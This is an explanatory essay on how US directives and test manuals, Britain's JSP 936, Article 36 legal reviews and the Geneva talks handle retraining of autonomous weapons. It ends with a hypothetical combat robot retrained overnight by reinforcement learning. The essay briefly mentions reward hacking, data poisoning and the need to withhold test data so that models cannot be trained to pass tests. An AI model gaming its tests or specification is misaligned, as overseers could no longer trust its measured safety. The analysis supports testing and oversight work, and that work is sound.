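The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a panel of three must approve it again before fielding.

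The directive also requires each change made after the first round of operational testing to go through "appropriate" verification, validation and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers have to look for new operating states and should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the whole system may need further operational testing.

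The directive also requires testers to confirm that a system's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and officials to check before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It is reasonable to require both quick changes and testing, because a weapon that nobody can correct and a hasty correction are both dangerous. But the directive sets no minimum number of tests and no rule for cases where testing takes longer than the commander can wait.

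Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, has asked when a retrained model needs a new senior review. The 2023 version of the directive requires one for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, so that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially" or "algorithm".

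The second omission matters because "algorithm" can be read in two ways. The department's testing manual defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining with the same method produces a new model and might not count as a change to the algorithm, even if the system's behaviour changes greatly. But the directive's phrase about reprogramming algorithms on new data suggests that "algorithm" includes whatever the system learned from the data. This reading makes more sense for safety, because the robot's behaviour, not its training method, affects the person in front of it.

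The reason for retraining could also trigger a review. If engineers retrain a robot because the enemy has found a new way to trip it, the expected countermeasures have changed, which is one of the listed grounds for review. Whether the change is substantial is again a matter of judgement.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The waiver does not cover the separate duties to retest a changed system and to review its legality.

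### Test guidance that leaves out reinforcement learning

For more detailed guidance, testers would normally turn to the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its rules on retraining are sensible. Test plans must state when, how and how often models are trained, including during test events. They must also identify the regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether an update has broken something. Program managers must set the criteria that trigger new testing after fielding, and testers must support ways of reverting to an earlier version if an update causes problems.

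Several other provisions in the manual would suit a fighting robot. Testers must withhold some test data from the developers so that nobody can train a model to pass the tests. They must also examine data poisoning, which an enemy could attempt physically by dropping to the ground at every light touch. According to the manual, repeated training on the same data can produce different models, so testing one model does not validate the next one trained the same way.

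However, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning. It concentrates on supervised learning because that is the most mature area, and the department plans to extend the manual when test procedures for other kinds of AI mature.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier stages of testing and discusses reinforcement learning, with robot motion controllers and automated defensive weapons among its examples. It advises testers to look for reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. For systems that keep learning in operation, it says regression tests need to cover the worst performance as well as the average.

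The guidebook explains that conventional test designs sample a limited number of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them, but a neural network can fail between two conditions in which it performed well. It therefore recommends searching for failures, using each result to choose the next test, much as a trained attacker searches for a robot's weaknesses. The directive requires testers to recheck a fighting policy after it is retrained. But the guidebook is only advisory, and it leaves its fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a future edition.

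### Pressure for faster approval in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December. It is unclear whether the department missed the deadline or has not released the update.

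Other documents from 2026 favour speed and more autonomy. An April revision of US targeting doctrine suggested that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The quoted passage comes from a chapter on the future, so it is better evidence of what planners expect than of current practice.

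In October the leaders of Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of military robots, wrote that the Pentagon would decide which systems to expand based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their letter. Combat is a realistic test of whether a robot wins, but a poor way to learn how often it attacks the wrong person, because every error counted is a casualty and soldiers may never find out who the victim was.

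A Pentagon software rule that took effect on 8 September requires human review of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule concerns code, so it probably does not cover overnight retraining, which changes the parameters of a robot's control policy but may leave the code unchanged.

Congress has considered a defence bill that would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June. Incident reports would be especially valuable for learned systems, because outsiders could check whether failures rise after updates.

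### Britain's rules and the legal review of weapons

JSP 936 (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, applies across the armed forces. Under it, senior officers are responsible for AI in their organisations, and project teams are expected to manage the risks of an AI system throughout its life, including when it changes. The policy adds to existing safety regulations, so a British combat robot would still need a safety case. It appears to leave each project to decide how much new evidence an update needs. This suits an organisation that uses AI for everything from paperwork to weapons, but it gives little help to an engineer who must assess a robot's newly learned behaviour at short notice.

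Britain must also review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit each one in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review for the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

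Article 36 contains no rule on whether a learned change makes a weapon new. On a strict view, any retraining makes it new, because lawyers can only judge what a weapon does, and retraining changes that. This would require a legal review after even trivial changes, such as a slightly longer step. States do not review a rifle again when a soldier learns to shoot better, but a soldier, unlike a policy, remains responsible for obeying the law after training. The ICRC's guide to weapons reviews (2006) recommends a new review if a state modifies a weapon after approval, though the guide predates weapons of this kind.

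The most workable rule is to require a new legal review when a learned change affects something the law protects. A new tendency to strike people on the ground would need a review, because they may be wounded or surrendering, but faster footwork would not. Lawyers can't find such a tendency by reading the robot's parameters, so the review depends on testers having tried the robot against an opponent who lies down.

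Legal reviews also take time. An American memorandum of October 2026 on weapons against drones calls for expedited legal reviews, generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Under the memorandum, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the official announcement. The Pentagon issued a corrected version in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memorandum does not apply to robots that fight people, but it shows that even an expedited review can take more than a week.

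### The Geneva talks

A treaty could settle some of these questions for many countries at once. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

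A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Before the conference, the experts had agreed only on possible elements of an instrument, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), so the mandate to draft one is real progress in that respect.

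Binding rules look unlikely. In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach to binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. These are among the countries whose agreement would matter most.

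None of the reported decisions deals with retraining. If the experts adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, they will have to decide how to show that a weapon is predictable and whether to require this again after every update. For now, the existing laws of war apply to these weapons as they do to any other.

### A policy retrained overnight

Suppose an army has 100 humanoid robots that search buildings and fight people inside. The robots choose whom to fight, and they use a boxing-style policy trained by reinforcement learning. One day, several enemy fighters beat them by dropping to the floor, which made the robots stumble. At 8 p.m. a central computer starts retraining the policy on the day's records. By 2 a.m. it has a version that stays upright and hits people who are lying down. The commander wants it installed in every robot by 6 a.m.

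| Rules | Needed before 6 a.m. | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Tests that safety features have not degraded, a legal review, and new senior approval if the change is substantial | What "substantial" means and how much testing is enough |
| US testing manual | Nothing, because it excludes reinforcement learning | How to test this kind of policy |
| US testing guidebook | Nothing binding; it advises regression tests of average and worst performance | When a policy passes |
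| EASA guidance, if it applied | Approval of the new frozen policy | How to assess a policy whose task is to hit people |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Renewed management of the risks, alongside an up-to-date safety case | How much new evidence a nightly update needs |
| Article 36 | A legal review, if the retrained robot counts as a new weapon | Whether retraining makes it new |
| Conventional weapons convention | Nothing specific to autonomous weapons | All of it, until the parties agree on an instrument |

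The American directive excludes "unarmed platforms". The army would have a weak case for putting a robot without a gun in that category, because the directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force and this robot's purpose is to hit people. The change also looks substantial, because it responds to a new enemy countermeasure and extends the robot's attacks to people in the position of the wounded. On a sensible reading, the robots would need new senior approval, but an officer who wanted the update could point out that the mission, the building and the training method were the same.

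Simulation could finish part of the testing in time. If a trial lasts three minutes and a simulator runs 4,096 bouts at once, as RoboStriker's did, 3,000 trials take three minutes even if the simulation runs no faster than real time. Five real robots would take 30 hours to complete the same number, not counting repairs or charging. Simulation could therefore reveal an update that makes the robots fall over. It could reveal the attacks on people lying down only if someone had added wounded and surrendering people to the test, and it would miss any fault that appears only on the physical machine.

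The legal review is the hardest part to finish overnight, because the reviewers have to decide whether the robot can tell a trick from a surrender. The safest course is to keep the old policy in the robots, warn the soldiers about the trick and release the update only after physical tests and the reviews. The robots would keep losing some fights until then. If the army can't accept that, it can withdraw them from buildings where they are likely to meet people.

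If an operator selected each opponent in the example, and the robot had no mode for selecting them itself, the directive would class the robot as semi-autonomous. It would still need testing and a legal review, but not approval from the three senior officials. The retrained policy would be just as dangerous to a man who fell to the floor and gave up, because the operator would have selected him while he was still standing.
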